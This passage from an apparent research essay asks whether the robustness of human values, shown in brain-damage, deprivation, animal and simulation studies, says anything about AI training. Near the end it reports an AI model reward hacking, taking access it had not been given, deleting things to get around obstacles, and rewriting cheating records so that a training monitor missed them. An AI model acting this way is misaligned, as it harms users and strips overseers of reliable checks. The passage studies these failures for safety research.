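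Selection had some chance to prepare people for losing a hemisphere, because strokes occurred in the ancestral environment even though surgeons did not exist. A stroke around birth affects roughly one baby in a few thousand and usually damages one side of the brain. By the same rough calculation as for blindness, a variant that increased the offspring of one child in 3,000 by half would have an average benefit of about 0.00017, which is above the threshold. Few of these strokes destroy a whole hemisphere, and few variants would help that much, so any such selection was probably weak, though not zero.

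A simpler explanation is that the brain has two roughly matching halves. Most of the structures that plausibly matter for caring about others, including those involved in reward and emotion, exist on both sides, and a hemispherectomy removes at most one of each pair. Similarly, the fact that people can live normally with one kidney doesn't show that they could live without any. *Functional outcomes in children related to self-care, mobility, and social function* reports that, among children who had a stroke early in life, social function was worse in those with injuries on both sides of the brain, which fits this explanation. AI systems don't normally have a second copy of whatever makes them care about people.

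### Prefrontal damage in infancy

If values survived any large change to the brain, they should survive damage to the prefrontal cortex. The most relevant part is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead near the midline and helps people use emotion in making decisions. In 1999 Anderson, Bechara and colleagues described two adults who had prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. A car had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents and had normal basic cognitive abilities.

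They lied, stole, neglected their own children and were sometimes violent, all without apparent remorse, according to Greene and Haidt (2002). The University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* reports that the researchers estimated that these people reasoned about moral questions like ten-year-olds. Anderson and colleagues compared the result to psychopathy.

People who suffer similar damage as adults also behave badly in many ways, but they usually still know the moral rules they learned earlier. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found that patients with early ventromedial damage were more willing than other people to approve of breaking a rule or harming someone for their own benefit, as people with psychopathy are. Patients with adult damage rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did. The region therefore seems to help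 people acquire concern for others, not only act on it.

The two early patients also had weak bodily reactions to the prospect of punishment, and attempts to change their behaviour failed. Shard theory would predict roughly this. If values build up through reinforcement, a child who barely registers the emotional consequences of its actions should fail to build some values. So these cases support Pope's account of how values form but count against his claim that the process is hard to break.

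In a later series of seven patients with early prefrontal damage, five had serious social and emotional problems despite fairly good intellectual abilities, one had social problems along with wider cognitive ones, and one had no significant impairment. Children with damage elsewhere in the brain did not show the same pattern. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes damage to the outer, upper part of the prefrontal cortex as less incapacitating, and damage near the midline or above the eyes as more likely to disrupt social development.

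The published cases probably exaggerate the danger. Doctors are more likely to investigate someone who steals and assaults people than someone who recovered from a head injury and treats others well. Two patients in an earlier report came to psychiatrists' attention because their behaviour was so abnormal. Hemispherectomy studies have the opposite bias, because researchers chose patients who functioned well. Comparing the two literatures without allowing for these biases would overstate the difference between them.

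A strange contrast probably remains. The patient with the tumour lost tissue only from the right frontal lobe, less than surgeons removed or disconnected in the three right-sided patients whom Kliemann and colleagues studied, yet he fared much worse. Kliemann and colleagues also remark that operations which remove far less tissue can leave more striking impairments. Perhaps an intact hemisphere reorganises more successfully when it does not have to work with a damaged one, or perhaps he was unlucky in some other way. One patient cannot settle the question, but his case casts doubt on the idea that an intact counterpart on the other side of the brain is always enough.

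### Children without a regular caregiver

Blindness, hemispherectomy and brain damage leave a child's family in place. In Romania before and after 1989, thousands of children with mostly ordinary brains spent their first years without a family, in orphanages where a few staff on rotating shifts looked after many infants.

In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues randomly assigned 136 institutionalised children, aged 6 to 31 months, to foster families or to the usual care. They also followed 72 children who had never lived in an institution. Orphanages may receive children who already have problems, but random assignment should make any such problems about equally common in the foster-care and usual-care groups.

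At three and a half years, about 49% of the fostered children had a secure attachment to a caregiver, compared with 18% of those in usual care and 65% of those who had always lived with families. A year later, a stranger came to the door and invited each child to leave with them. About 45% of the children in usual care went, compared with 24% of the fostered children and 4% of those who had always lived with families. At twelve, children who had been in institutions scored higher on callous and unemotional traits than children who had not. Fostering reduced these traits in boys but had no clear effect in girls. Many children in the usual-care group later moved to families too, so these comparisons probably understate the harm of staying in an institution.

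The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children adopted from Romania by English families before the age of three and a half, most of them from institutions, and 52 children adopted within England. A child's age at adoption depended largely on how old the child was when Romania's communist regime fell, although the researchers did not assign anyone at random. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the English adoptees, even in their twenties. Those who had spent longer more often had autistic features, attention problems and an indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers. Around a fifth of this second group had none of the tracked problems at any assessment.

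Most of these children did not become cruel, and following a stranger out of the door is not a moral failing. The measure of callousness is the most relevant here, and its results were mixed. Still, the two studies show that a configuration that evolution kept can produce unusual social motives when regular caregivers are missing. Evolution could hardly have prepared infants for this, since for most of human history a baby with no regular caregiver would have died. The children who left early recovered quickly, which is also evidence of robustness, but only to a short interruption.

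### Weighing the cases

| Case | What changed | Could selection have prepared development for it? | Social and moral development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness from birth | Visual experience, rewards that depend on sight, and the jobs of the visual cortex | Weakly at best for blindness itself, but plausibly for bonding in the dark | Some delay in understanding other minds, then typical; no known deficit in concern for others, but few direct tests |
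| One hemisphere from childhood | Half the cortex, and sometimes deeper structures on the same side | Perhaps weakly, through strokes around birth | Good recognition of emotion; trouble with sarcasm and lies; values mostly unmeasured |
| Prefrontal damage in infancy | A region that helps people learn from emotional consequences | Hardly | Often serious antisocial conduct and self-interested moral judgement; some people unaffected |
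| Institutional deprivation | Caregivers and conversation, with the inherited configuration unchanged | Hardly | Insecure attachment and indiscriminate friendliness; more callous traits; much better outcomes after early removal |

Pope thinks blind people and people with one hemisphere acquire ordinary values because learning in a large network is intrinsically robust. Another possible explanation is that humans evolved to tolerate darkness and injury to one side of the brain, and that this tolerance happens to extend to the modern cases.

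Neither reading fits all the evidence. The reuse of the visual cortex looks intrinsic, because it goes far beyond any change that selection could have acted on. But if the tolerance were wholly intrinsic and general, the amount of change should matter more than its location, and the reverse seems to be true. Losing a hemisphere can do less harm than losing part of a frontal lobe, and a child can do without light more easily than without a caregiver. Value formation seems to tolerate large changes, except in a few respects where it tolerates only small ones.

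The model of a configuration as 100 switches shows how much the failures matter. In that model, two harmless random accidents favoured the hypothesis that only one switch matters over the hypothesis that 20 do by almost 90 to 1. A harmful accident is about nine times as likely if 20 switches matter, so adding one harmful accident cuts the ratio to about 10 to 1. That ratio would still support Pope substantially if the real changes were random, but it is too generous because they aren't. Blindness begins in the eyes or optic nerves, far from the machinery of caring, and a hemispherectomy usually leaves one copy of that machinery behind. On either hypothesis, ordinary values are therefore less surprising after these changes than after ten random flips.

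The cases establish a good deal of local robustness that ordinary variation among people could not have revealed. Someone can lack a major sense or, in at least some cases, half their cortex, and still become recognisably humane. This is evidence against the view that the selection argument explains away all the apparent robustness of human values.

We can't estimate the viable fraction from these people, because they all started from a human configuration and changed one thing about it. The blind and the people with one hemisphere show that humane values survive some larger changes than anyone could have known from healthy people, and the prefrontal patients show that other changes can cause a sharp loss of those values. But the observations in the table would be the same whether the space of configurations contained no other regions that produce humane values or a million of them. The switches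 avoid this problem only because the model assumes a single region with a simple shape. An engineer who trains a network with a different architecture and different rewards starts elsewhere in the space, and we can't tell from these human cases how far that starting point is from the nearest configuration that produces humane values.

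## Does caring about others depend on a particular reward function?

People who are born blind or lose a brain hemisphere still have human reward circuitry, so their cases can't show what would happen to a learner with different rewards. If nearly any learner that grows up among others comes to care about them, evolution had few uncaring configurations to discard, and selection explains little of why humans are so reliably kind. Evolution had many to discard if caring requires special reward circuitry. Steven Byrnes and Beren Millidge, who both look to neuroscience for ideas about AI alignment, have argued for opposite answers.

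### Inborn social drives

Byrnes (2026), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out random. The steering part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies, including those that send out rewards. Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice to social instincts built into the steering part. Pope would accept most of this description of the two parts, but he expects crude rewards to be enough for people to come to care about others.

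*Social drives 1* (2025) proposes that a single circuit is behind many social drives. The proposed circuit responds to thoughts about other people, and its output depends on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's happiness is rewarding and a friend's pain is unpleasant, which is called Sympathy Reward. If the friend is also thinking about you, their good opinion is rewarding, which is called Approval Reward. For an enemy the signs reverse, so the same circuit that produces kindness also makes it feel good to see the enemy suffer or to pick a fight.

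Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead people to help. Watching another person suffer is unpleasant, and people can end the unpleasantness by relieving the suffering, looking away, or coming to see the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking than that people look away. He explains this partly through Approval Reward, since people enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) suggests that people imagine how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that this is what we call pride.

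What people feel this pride about depends on whom they admire. In Byrnes's example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud to wear them. By the same mechanism, someone whose friends admired cruelty would take pride in cruelty, so Approval Reward could make a society's values uniform without making them kind. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's post on Approval Reward, pointed out that Approval Reward can keep people enforcing a norm but that something else must have led them to start. Byrnes agreed that the process probably needs two steps, with social patterns first arising for other reasons.

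In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes claims that a powerful reinforcement learner with the wrong reward function would not care whether people lived or died, and that nobody knows the right one. For example, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because it can only follow lies that someone detects. Byrnes thinks human social rewards partly escape this problem because they respond to a person's thoughts as well as to visible behaviour, so an undetected lie can still feel shameful. Nearly all the reward functions that AI researchers use depend only on behaviour and its visible effects, so if Byrnes is right, human reward circuitry differs from them in a way that matters for kindness.

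His account also explains why blind people care about others too. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) lists the cues by which he thinks the brain recognises other people, such as faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. A blind child can't see faces or how people walk, but can still hear speech and feel soft touch.

However, the circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says that it needs much more experimental work. Even if confirmed, it would only show how humans come to care about others, and other reward functions might produce the same care in another way. Byrnes argues that most would not, because a learner comes to want whatever predicts its rewards, and other people's welfare won't predict them unless the reward function makes it do so. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he adds that kindness seems natural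 to people because they have Approval Reward themselves. If so, our sense of how common kindness is among possible minds comes from a sample filtered for minds with Approval Reward.

### Empathy as a mistake

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that other people's welfare affects a learner's motives even if its rewards are entirely selfish. A brain can't try every situation to find out how rewarding it is, so it has to learn a reward model, which estimates the reward from the brain's representation of a situation. An efficient brain will represent a burned hand in much the same way whoever's hand it is, since separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. A reward model that has learned from one's own burns will then predict a negative reward when somebody else is burned, and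 the brain will be motivated to prevent the burn.

Millidge therefore thinks empathy did not need selection to arise. Selection could strengthen it, as it plausibly did for parental care, or suppress it towards rivals. He predicts that all mammals and birds have some empathy, because they share this design, and that it is strongest towards those most like themselves.

The evidence fits this account fairly well. Rats will give up food if pressing the lever for it also shocks another rat, and apes and crows comfort the losers of fights. People feel more empathy for members of their own group, and for species more closely related to us. Millidge also cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, whose brains at first responded to the suffering of both groups and then suppressed the response to the other side. We would expect this order if empathy comes by default and people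 learn whom to exclude. He explains psychopathy as a fault in the reward model, since it often comes with an underactive amygdala and trouble learning from punishment. The patients with early prefrontal damage, who barely reacted to the prospect of punishment, fit the same pattern.

But most of this evidence fits Byrnes's theory too. Mammals and birds all have a hypothalamus, so they could have inherited social circuitry from a common ancestor as easily as they could have inherited a way of learning. Some observations fit Byrnes's theory better than Millidge's. One commenter on Byrnes's work noted that territorial mammals show no general empathy, though they have the same kind of cortex as sociable ones. Millidge would have to say that selection suppressed empathy in each territorial species.

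### How long would the mistake last?

Byrnes objected in the comments on Millidge's post that if the reward model predicts pain and no pain arrives, the brain should correct the model.

To see how this works, suppose a reward model adds up one weight for each feature of a situation. "I am hurt" has the features *hurt* and *self*, and "Ahmed is hurt" has *hurt* and *other*. All three weights start at 0, and each injury to the learner brings a reward of −1. Learning divides the blame equally, so *hurt* and *self* each end up at −0.5. When the learner first sees Ahmed hurt, the predicted reward is

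−0.5 + 0 = −0.5.

The learner now dislikes Ahmed's pain half as much as its own, although no reward taught it to care about him. This is Millidge's effect. But the actual reward when it sees him hurt is 0, so the learner corrects the weights on *hurt* and *other*. If each sighting removes a fifth of the remaining error, the dislike falls to about 0.05 after ten sightings. When the learner is later hurt itself, it attributes more of the penalty to *self*, and eventually it dislikes only its own pain.

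In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes compares this to a child who loves tofu and may expect to love feta because it looks similar, but learns otherwise at the first bite. He thinks empathy from this source would not last five minutes. Such a brief confusion could hardly explain why people endure torture for others.

Millidge conceded much of this. He agreed that people do lose empathy with age and experience, and that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect, as another commenter had argued. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain detects the empathic signal and attaches a real reward to it, positive or negative depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. In the example, if the sight of Ahmed in pain always brought a real reward of −0.3, the prediction would settle at −0.3. This is close to the circuit Byrnes proposed, so the two disagree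 less than the titles of their posts suggest.

Byrnes gives a similar explanation for why people fear things they can't see. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one you only know is behind you. If only the learned predictions carried over from visible spiders to unseen ones, the brain would soon learn that closing your eyes stops the unpleasantness. Since people stay afraid with their eyes shut, he infers that the reward signal itself responds to the thought of the spider. Sympathy for a faraway friend would work the same way.

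Another commenter proposed that the right environment might preserve empathy without extra circuitry. A small child eats better when its parents are well and happy, so a reward model that values their happiness makes accurate predictions and needs no correction. Byrnes answered that children also learn that driving a car would be bad for them, and drop that belief as soon as they are old enough to drive. Adults still depend on one another, which weakens his reply a little. But people hope a powerful AI system would care about them even when it gains nothing by doing so.

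Byrnes therefore has the stronger argument about what sustains empathy. Some feature of the reward function has to do it, though that feature could be quite simple. The hard part is attaching a reward to the thought of a friend in pain, because the brain learns that thought during life and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. Millidge's overlap between self and other may solve much of it by giving an inborn circuit something familiar to respond to, and Byrnes also thinks the overlap may be one ingredient of human social instincts. The more of the problem the overlap solves, the fewer special parts evolution had to find, and the larger the viable fraction is likely to be among learners built like mammals.

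### Rewards that people learn

Both accounts assume that learned motives need continuing support from inborn rewards. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) reviews evidence that some learned motives become partly independent of those rewards. He uses "reward function" to mean all the values a brain gives to outcomes when planning, whether inborn or acquired.

His main example is an experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a signal came before sugar water, and later pressed a lever just to produce the signal. To rule out that they were pressing because they still expected sugar, the researchers paired the sugar with a chemical that made the rats ill, so that they no longer wanted it. The rats kept pressing for the signal, which had evidently become valuable in its own right.

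This result counts against the idea that the brain quickly unlearns any desire that inborn rewards no longer support. If a signal for sugar can keep its value after the sugar has lost its own, people might keep caring about their parents after they stop depending on them. But the experiment doesn't show how long such a value can last, and a rat's attraction to a signal is limited evidence about why people care about strangers throughout their lives.

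Rigoli also describes imitative incentive learning, in which a person adopts someone else's aims. A child might come to care about injured birds because an admired aunt does, without any inborn reward for helping birds. Concern for others could then spread well beyond what the genome rewards, which would make the exact reward function less important. But imitation would spread contempt for outsiders just as easily, and someone must already have an aim before others can copy it. Rigoli counts some social motives as inborn, because very young children help others and seek closeness in every culture studied. His account reduces the number of special rewards that kindness needs, but it doesn't show that kindness needs none.

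### Changing the strength of a reward

Pope says that a slightly stronger reward for playing with dogs produces someone slightly fonder of dogs. This claim is about small changes to a working reward function. Byrnes's favourite example of sensitivity to the reward function is the game-playing system AlphaZero, which becomes superhuman at winning when the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs are swapped, the same program becomes superhuman at losing.

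These claims are compatible. Suppose a person helps whenever *s* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to someone else, *c* is the helper's loss and *s* is the strength of sympathy. At *s* = 0.5, the person helps when the benefit is more than twice the loss. At *s* = 0.6, the benefit need only exceed 1.67 times the loss, so the person is slightly kinder, as Pope would expect. But a change of the same size from 0.05 to −0.05 turns someone who helps only when the benefit is more than 20 times the loss into someone who will accept a loss to do harm. In Byrnes's circuit, reclassifying a friend as an enemy, which people often do, causes this kind of reversal.

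Ordinary genetic variation supports Pope on small changes in strength, but it reveals little about reversed signs, which selection would have kept rare.

The effect of a reward also depends on the learner's other rewards and on how much power the learner has. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes warns that a powerful AI system with only Sympathy Reward might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. He thinks Approval Reward pushes against this in people by leading them to respect one another's wishes and take pride in following norms. Even both rewards together might fail in a very powerful system. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught, and a system that nobody could catch would have no reason to imagine that. But he also notes that people take pride in good deeds nobody will ever see, and he went back and forth on the question for a long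 time. A person who liked dogs slightly too much would do little harm, but that may be partly because people have little power.

### Voles and foxes

Prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, can bond without working receptors for the hormone oxytocin. Researchers thought for decades that the voles needed these receptors, because drugs that blocked them disrupted bonding. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues used gene editing to breed prairie voles without working receptors, and the voles still formed pairs and raised young. A later study of such voles, by Annaliese Beery and colleagues, found that they took up to a week to come to prefer a familiar companion, whereas ordinary voles took about a day.

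This is good evidence for local robustness because the experiment changed the social circuitry itself, which mostly didn't happen in the human cases in the previous section. A vole that never had the receptor apparently develops in a way that makes up for its absence. But the experiment removed only one part of the circuit, and selection had shaped all the rest.

Comparing species, however, suggests that inherited social circuitry matters. Meadow voles are close relatives of prairie voles but usually don't form pairs. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues found that prairie voles spent more time grooming a familiar companion that had just received electric shocks, and that meadow voles did not. It is unlikely that only one of the species has a learned reward model, so that probably doesn't explain the difference. Millidge could again reply that selection suppressed an original empathy in meadow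 voles.

Foxes show how quickly selection can change such circuitry. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia, later continued by Lyudmila Trut, that bred only the tamest foxes in each generation. By the tenth generation, 18% of cubs eagerly sought human contact, and by the twentieth 35% did. A line bred for aggression remained hostile. So a fox's social motives depend heavily on inherited settings, and selection that rewards partial success can shift them within decades. The experiment began with foxes from fur farms, where people had already bred them for generations, which gave selection a head start. And a fox that whimpers for attention doesn't necessarily care how the person feels.

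### Evolving social rewards in simulated agents

Simulations, unlike animal studies, can rerun evolution with a different filter. In AI, an engineer normally supplies the reward function, whereas in animals it ultimately comes from evolution (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*). In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let simulated evolution supply the reward function for a population of 50 agents, which played two games in groups of five.

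In both games, an agent earned one point for each apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clear waste from a water supply, which earned no points. In Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so greedy picking ruined the orchard for everyone. Agents could also give up one point to fine another agent 50 points.

Besides its own points, each agent could receive a social reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from the points that all five players had recently earned. The formula was

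*u* = **v**ᵀ σ(**W**ᵀ**f** + **b**),

where **f** lists the recent earnings, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and **W**, **b** and **v** are adjustable numbers. Depending on these numbers, another player's success could be pleasant, unpleasant or irrelevant. Agents learned how to play by reinforcement, while simulated evolution slowly changed the numbers.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of selecting social rewards. Under individual selection, each agent had its own social reward, and evolution favoured agents that earned more points for themselves. Assortative selection used the same rule but matched cooperative agents with each other. Under shared-reward selection, all five players in a game used the same social reward, and evolution favoured social rewards that raised the group's total. Each agent's learned behaviour was still judged by the points that agent earned.

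| Social reward | Partners | Group's total in Cleanup | Group's total in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

Agents without a social reward never solved either game, even with the most cooperative partners. This supports Byrnes's view that learning among others isn't enough. But a social reward didn't help much either when evolution selected it for individual success among random partners. It tended to become selfish, because an agent that cleaned the water mostly fed its competitors. The learning algorithm, the games and the range of possible social rewards were the same in every case, and the method of selection determined which rewards survived.

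The other conditions show that learners of this kind don't naturally come to value each other's success. An observer who saw only the agents from shared-reward selection might think they do, because those agents are all cooperative. We are in that observer's position with humans, since we have only the outcome of the one filter that evolution applied.

The surviving social rewards also resemble the switches discussed earlier. The numbers in **W** tended to be positive but otherwise arbitrary, since their exact sizes were under little selection pressure. Someone who studied only the survivors would see harmless variation in these sizes and little or no variation in their signs. The rest of the formula depended on the game. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. Harvest needed a more complicated reward with two strong, opposing parts, perhaps because agents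 also had to discourage one another from picking too much.

In Cleanup, agents needed a special reward to care about others, but a very simple one was enough. That is encouraging for Pope, but the researchers had already done the hardest part by giving each agent the exact number of points the others had earned. A brain has to work out how someone else is doing from their face, voice and behaviour. Results were generally worse and less stable when the social reward depended instead on what the agents' own networks predicted they would earn.

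The study wasn't designed to test Millidge's theory either. The agents had small networks and didn't need rich models of one another, so there was little overlap between self and other that could produce empathy. They also inherited learned behaviour from successful agents, as if children were born with their parents' skills. The researchers searched for social rewards that worked rather than sampling them at random, so we can't tell from the results what share of all social rewards would have worked.

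*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes a smaller experiment that did cover every possibility. It divided the screen of the video game Pong into three regions and set the reward to 0 or 1 while the ball was in each, which gives eight reward functions. It then searched for the best ones for winning, losing and keeping the ball in play. For keeping the ball in play, the surviving function rewarded the agent when the ball got past the opponent as well as while it was between the paddles, although rewarding only the latter seems the obvious choice. For losing, the surviving function gave no reward at all, since an agent that learns nothing loses anyway. Ties were settled at random, so exactly which functions survived means little, but the results show how hard it can be to guess what behaviour a reward will produce.

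### A searched reward under new conditions

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested what happens to a selected reward function when conditions change. Agents had to find their way through small grids of rooms with keys and locked doors. Besides the reward for finishing the task, they had four inborn "needs", which they could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door. Each need *h* is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, and some needs grow back with time. The total drive is

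*V* = Σ *w h*²,

where *w* is the weight of each need, and the agent's reward at each step is the amount by which *V* falls.

Each candidate reward function consisted of 12 numbers. One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, also tried 120 but concentrated on regions where earlier candidates had done well. Training each candidate several times on two tasks and retesting the finalists took 1,560 runs. Each candidate's score was the agent's average success rate over all of training, so it measured both how quickly and how well the agent learned.

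Metoyer then tried the winner of each search on a task that neither search had used:

| Inborn reward | Average score on the new task | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed for the task | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward clearly helped under conditions that were new to it. But the new task also involved keys and doors, so this resembles congruent robustness, in which tolerance of familiar difficulties extends to similar ones. The hand-designed reward did much better. Besides rewarding exploration, it counted only picking up keys and opening the locked door, and the need to open that door kept growing until the agent opened it. Metoyer suggests that this growing need kept drawing agents towards the door, but did not test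 the explanation.

Metoyer next gave agents a free action that reset all four needs to zero, a kind of change that the search had never included. When agents were retrained with the CMA-ES reward on one of the original tasks with this action available, their average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and they solved the task in 4 of 20 runs instead of all 20. Agents with no inborn needs had scored 0.286 on the same task, so the selected reward was worse than none when the reset action was available.

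Most of the collapse follows from how the reward is calculated. The four weights add up to about 2.56, so the drive at the start is 2.56 × 0.5² = 0.64. An agent normally collects this reward bit by bit as it explores, picks up the key and opens the door, but one press of the reset collects all of it at once. Only the need for new views grows back, so after that the key and door bring no further inner reward. Late in training, the agents pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent acting at random would. Their behaviour in general stayed close to random because the needs no longer guided it.

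This is a small but clean demonstration of the selection argument. The search filtered out rewards that failed on its training tasks, and the surviving reward looked robust on those tasks and on a similar one. The search had not penalised rewards that a reset could exploit, so the surviving reward had no protection against that exploit. Metoyer concludes that engineers should include in the search the exploits they can anticipate.

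The experiment also contains a point in Pope's favour. The random search did about as well as CMA-ES on the training tasks. Metoyer suggests that four yes-or-no choices mattered most, namely whether picking things up and operating doors were each rewarding, and whether each need stayed satisfied once met. A random candidate gets all four right about one time in 16. By the formula used earlier, the chance that 120 random draws include at least one such candidate is

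1 − (15/16)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.9996.

If human social rewards are like this, engineers could find a good set without anything like evolution. The estimate is a rough guess that Metoyer did not test. A bigger problem is that the search was easy because Metoyer had already chosen the list of needs. Picking things up and opening doors are obviously relevant to finding keys, but nobody has a similar list for compassion or knows how to detect each item inside a learned model of the world.

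None of the agents in these simulations has values the way people do. Metoyer's agents have no one to care about, and Wang and colleagues' agents respond to numbers that the experimenters gave them. The simulations can show that a filter can make a reward look more dependable than it is, which is a claim about selection and doesn't depend on how sophisticated the learner is. But we can't learn the viable fraction for human values from them, because it depends on what the simulations leave out.

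People also cope with some shortcuts that natural selection never tested. Addictive drugs stimulate reward circuitry much as the reset did, yet many people avoid them in advance, and Byrnes notes that some addicted people take medicines that block the pleasure. Shard theory would explain this as people protecting values they had formed earlier. Metoyer's agents could not have formed other values first, because the reset was available from the first step of their training. Metoyer did not test whether an agent that had already learned to open doors would ignore the reset when it appeared. If it did, that would support Pope's view that the order of experience can protect values that the reward function alone does not.

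## Are the training setups of AI systems unfiltered?

Metoyer's search threw out reward functions that failed on its training tasks, and AI developers throw out training setups for similar reasons. The last premise of the selection argument, that engineers' configurations have not passed the filter that human brains passed, is therefore true, but it leaves out the engineers' own filters. Engineers might also use the results of evolution's filter, either by copying the way humans come to care about others or by training systems on what humans have written.

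### Aeroplanes and mechanisms

Alex Turner replied in 2022 that planes fly without having evolved. This refutes the claim that unfiltered designs must fail, but not the weaker claim that human reliability is poor evidence that such designs will succeed.

The history of flight supports both points. Most people who built flying machines before 1903 failed, although all of them had seen birds fly reliably. The Wright brothers succeeded partly because they built a filter. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected, they tested about 200 model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. This worked because lift is easy to measure and a wing that performs well in a tunnel usually performs well outdoors, but there is no comparable test for compassion.

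Turner also objected that "because selection pressure", which he called a curiosity-stopper, may explain how a behaviour arose but not how a brain produces it. That is a fair complaint about people who treat evolution as a complete explanation of kindness. But the selection argument is about how much an observation proves, and we can judge that without knowing the mechanism, just as Wald could infer that engines were vulnerable without knowing how a bullet stops one.

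Knowing the mechanism would still make the argument much less important. Someone who knew how a learning process and its rewards produce concern for others could predict the outcome for a new system without asking how often such systems succeed. Another defender of shard theory added that no bird can lift a ton, but aircraft using the same aerodynamics can. The limits of human kindness need not apply to a machine built on the same principles.

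When a critic asked for an example of a mechanistic explanation, Turner sketched one in which people are nice because reward circuits A, B and C reinforced certain context-dependent habits. In this sketch, most children develop this way because of experiences D, E and F, which come after they have learned the relevant concepts, as developmental findings G, H and I show. Turner said he could fill in only parts of this so far, and most of the letters remain unspecified. Byrnes's hypothesized social circuit is a candidate for one of them.

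A list of parts might not be enough either. One participant suspected that human kindness depends less on any particular mechanism than on how evolution tuned many crude rewards until they balanced one another. If so, a copy with the right parts at the wrong strengths could turn out differently, and engineers would have to find the right strengths by trial and error. The Wright brothers faced a similar problem. Wilbur saw that birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips, but he didn't know how to make an artificial wing do the same until he happened to twist a long cardboard box in the bicycle shop.

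### What developers discard

Engineers filter training setups long before they test for anything like values. They try different learning rates, network sizes and mixtures of data, usually on small networks, and keep whatever gives the best predictions or benchmark scores. They also abandon large training runs that become unstable. This removes setups that learn badly, but it removes those that produce bad values only if the bad values also lower the scores.

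Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the later filters for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Before training, the company checked the practice tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating and for situations in which gaining power would help. During training, it monitored the model's attempts at the tasks. It then ran alignment tests and continued monitoring the model once its own employees were using it.

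According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), a team spent 24 hours looking for problems before Anthropic let the model act as an agent inside the company. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes the main behavioural test. An investigator model put the new model through 2,300 simulated sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a separate judge model scored the new model's behaviour on roughly 30 scales.

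All of these stages have gaps. The check of practice tasks found numerous problems but missed some. In Anthropic's trial of the training monitor, it caught about 90% of a set of known cheats. The cheats it missed included doing only the graded part of a task and stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. The test suite did not reveal the most worrying behaviour, which came to light when employees used the model for complex work. Anthropic admitted that when it first put the model to use, it did not know how much risk the model posed.

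Natural selection would have left fewer copies of the faulty design. Anthropic instead kept the model and added practice tasks that penalised actions such as taking access it had not been given or deleting things to get around an obstacle. Correcting a design is a different kind of filter from discarding it.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned would pass. A developer who discards every failure and tries another idea will end up with an aligned model half the time. But a developer who trains a model to pass the test may only turn a misaligned model that fails into one that passes, in which case the chance of alignment stays near 10%. The post compares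 this to wanting to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence is a decent test, but if you print the sentence on a poster first, people will look it up.

Anthropic demonstrated the danger on a small scale by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating so that the training monitor would be less likely to flag them. None of the cheats fell below the level that Anthropic would treat as a severe problem when the model had one attempt, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, the company builds a separate, simpler test for developing a fix and draws the training data for the fix from a third source. The separation isn't perfect,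 because a technical error gave the code that assigned rewards access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training objectives already include many rough stand-ins for alignment, so developers have to choose which to train on and which to hold back. That seems right, but the reason for holding some back still applies.

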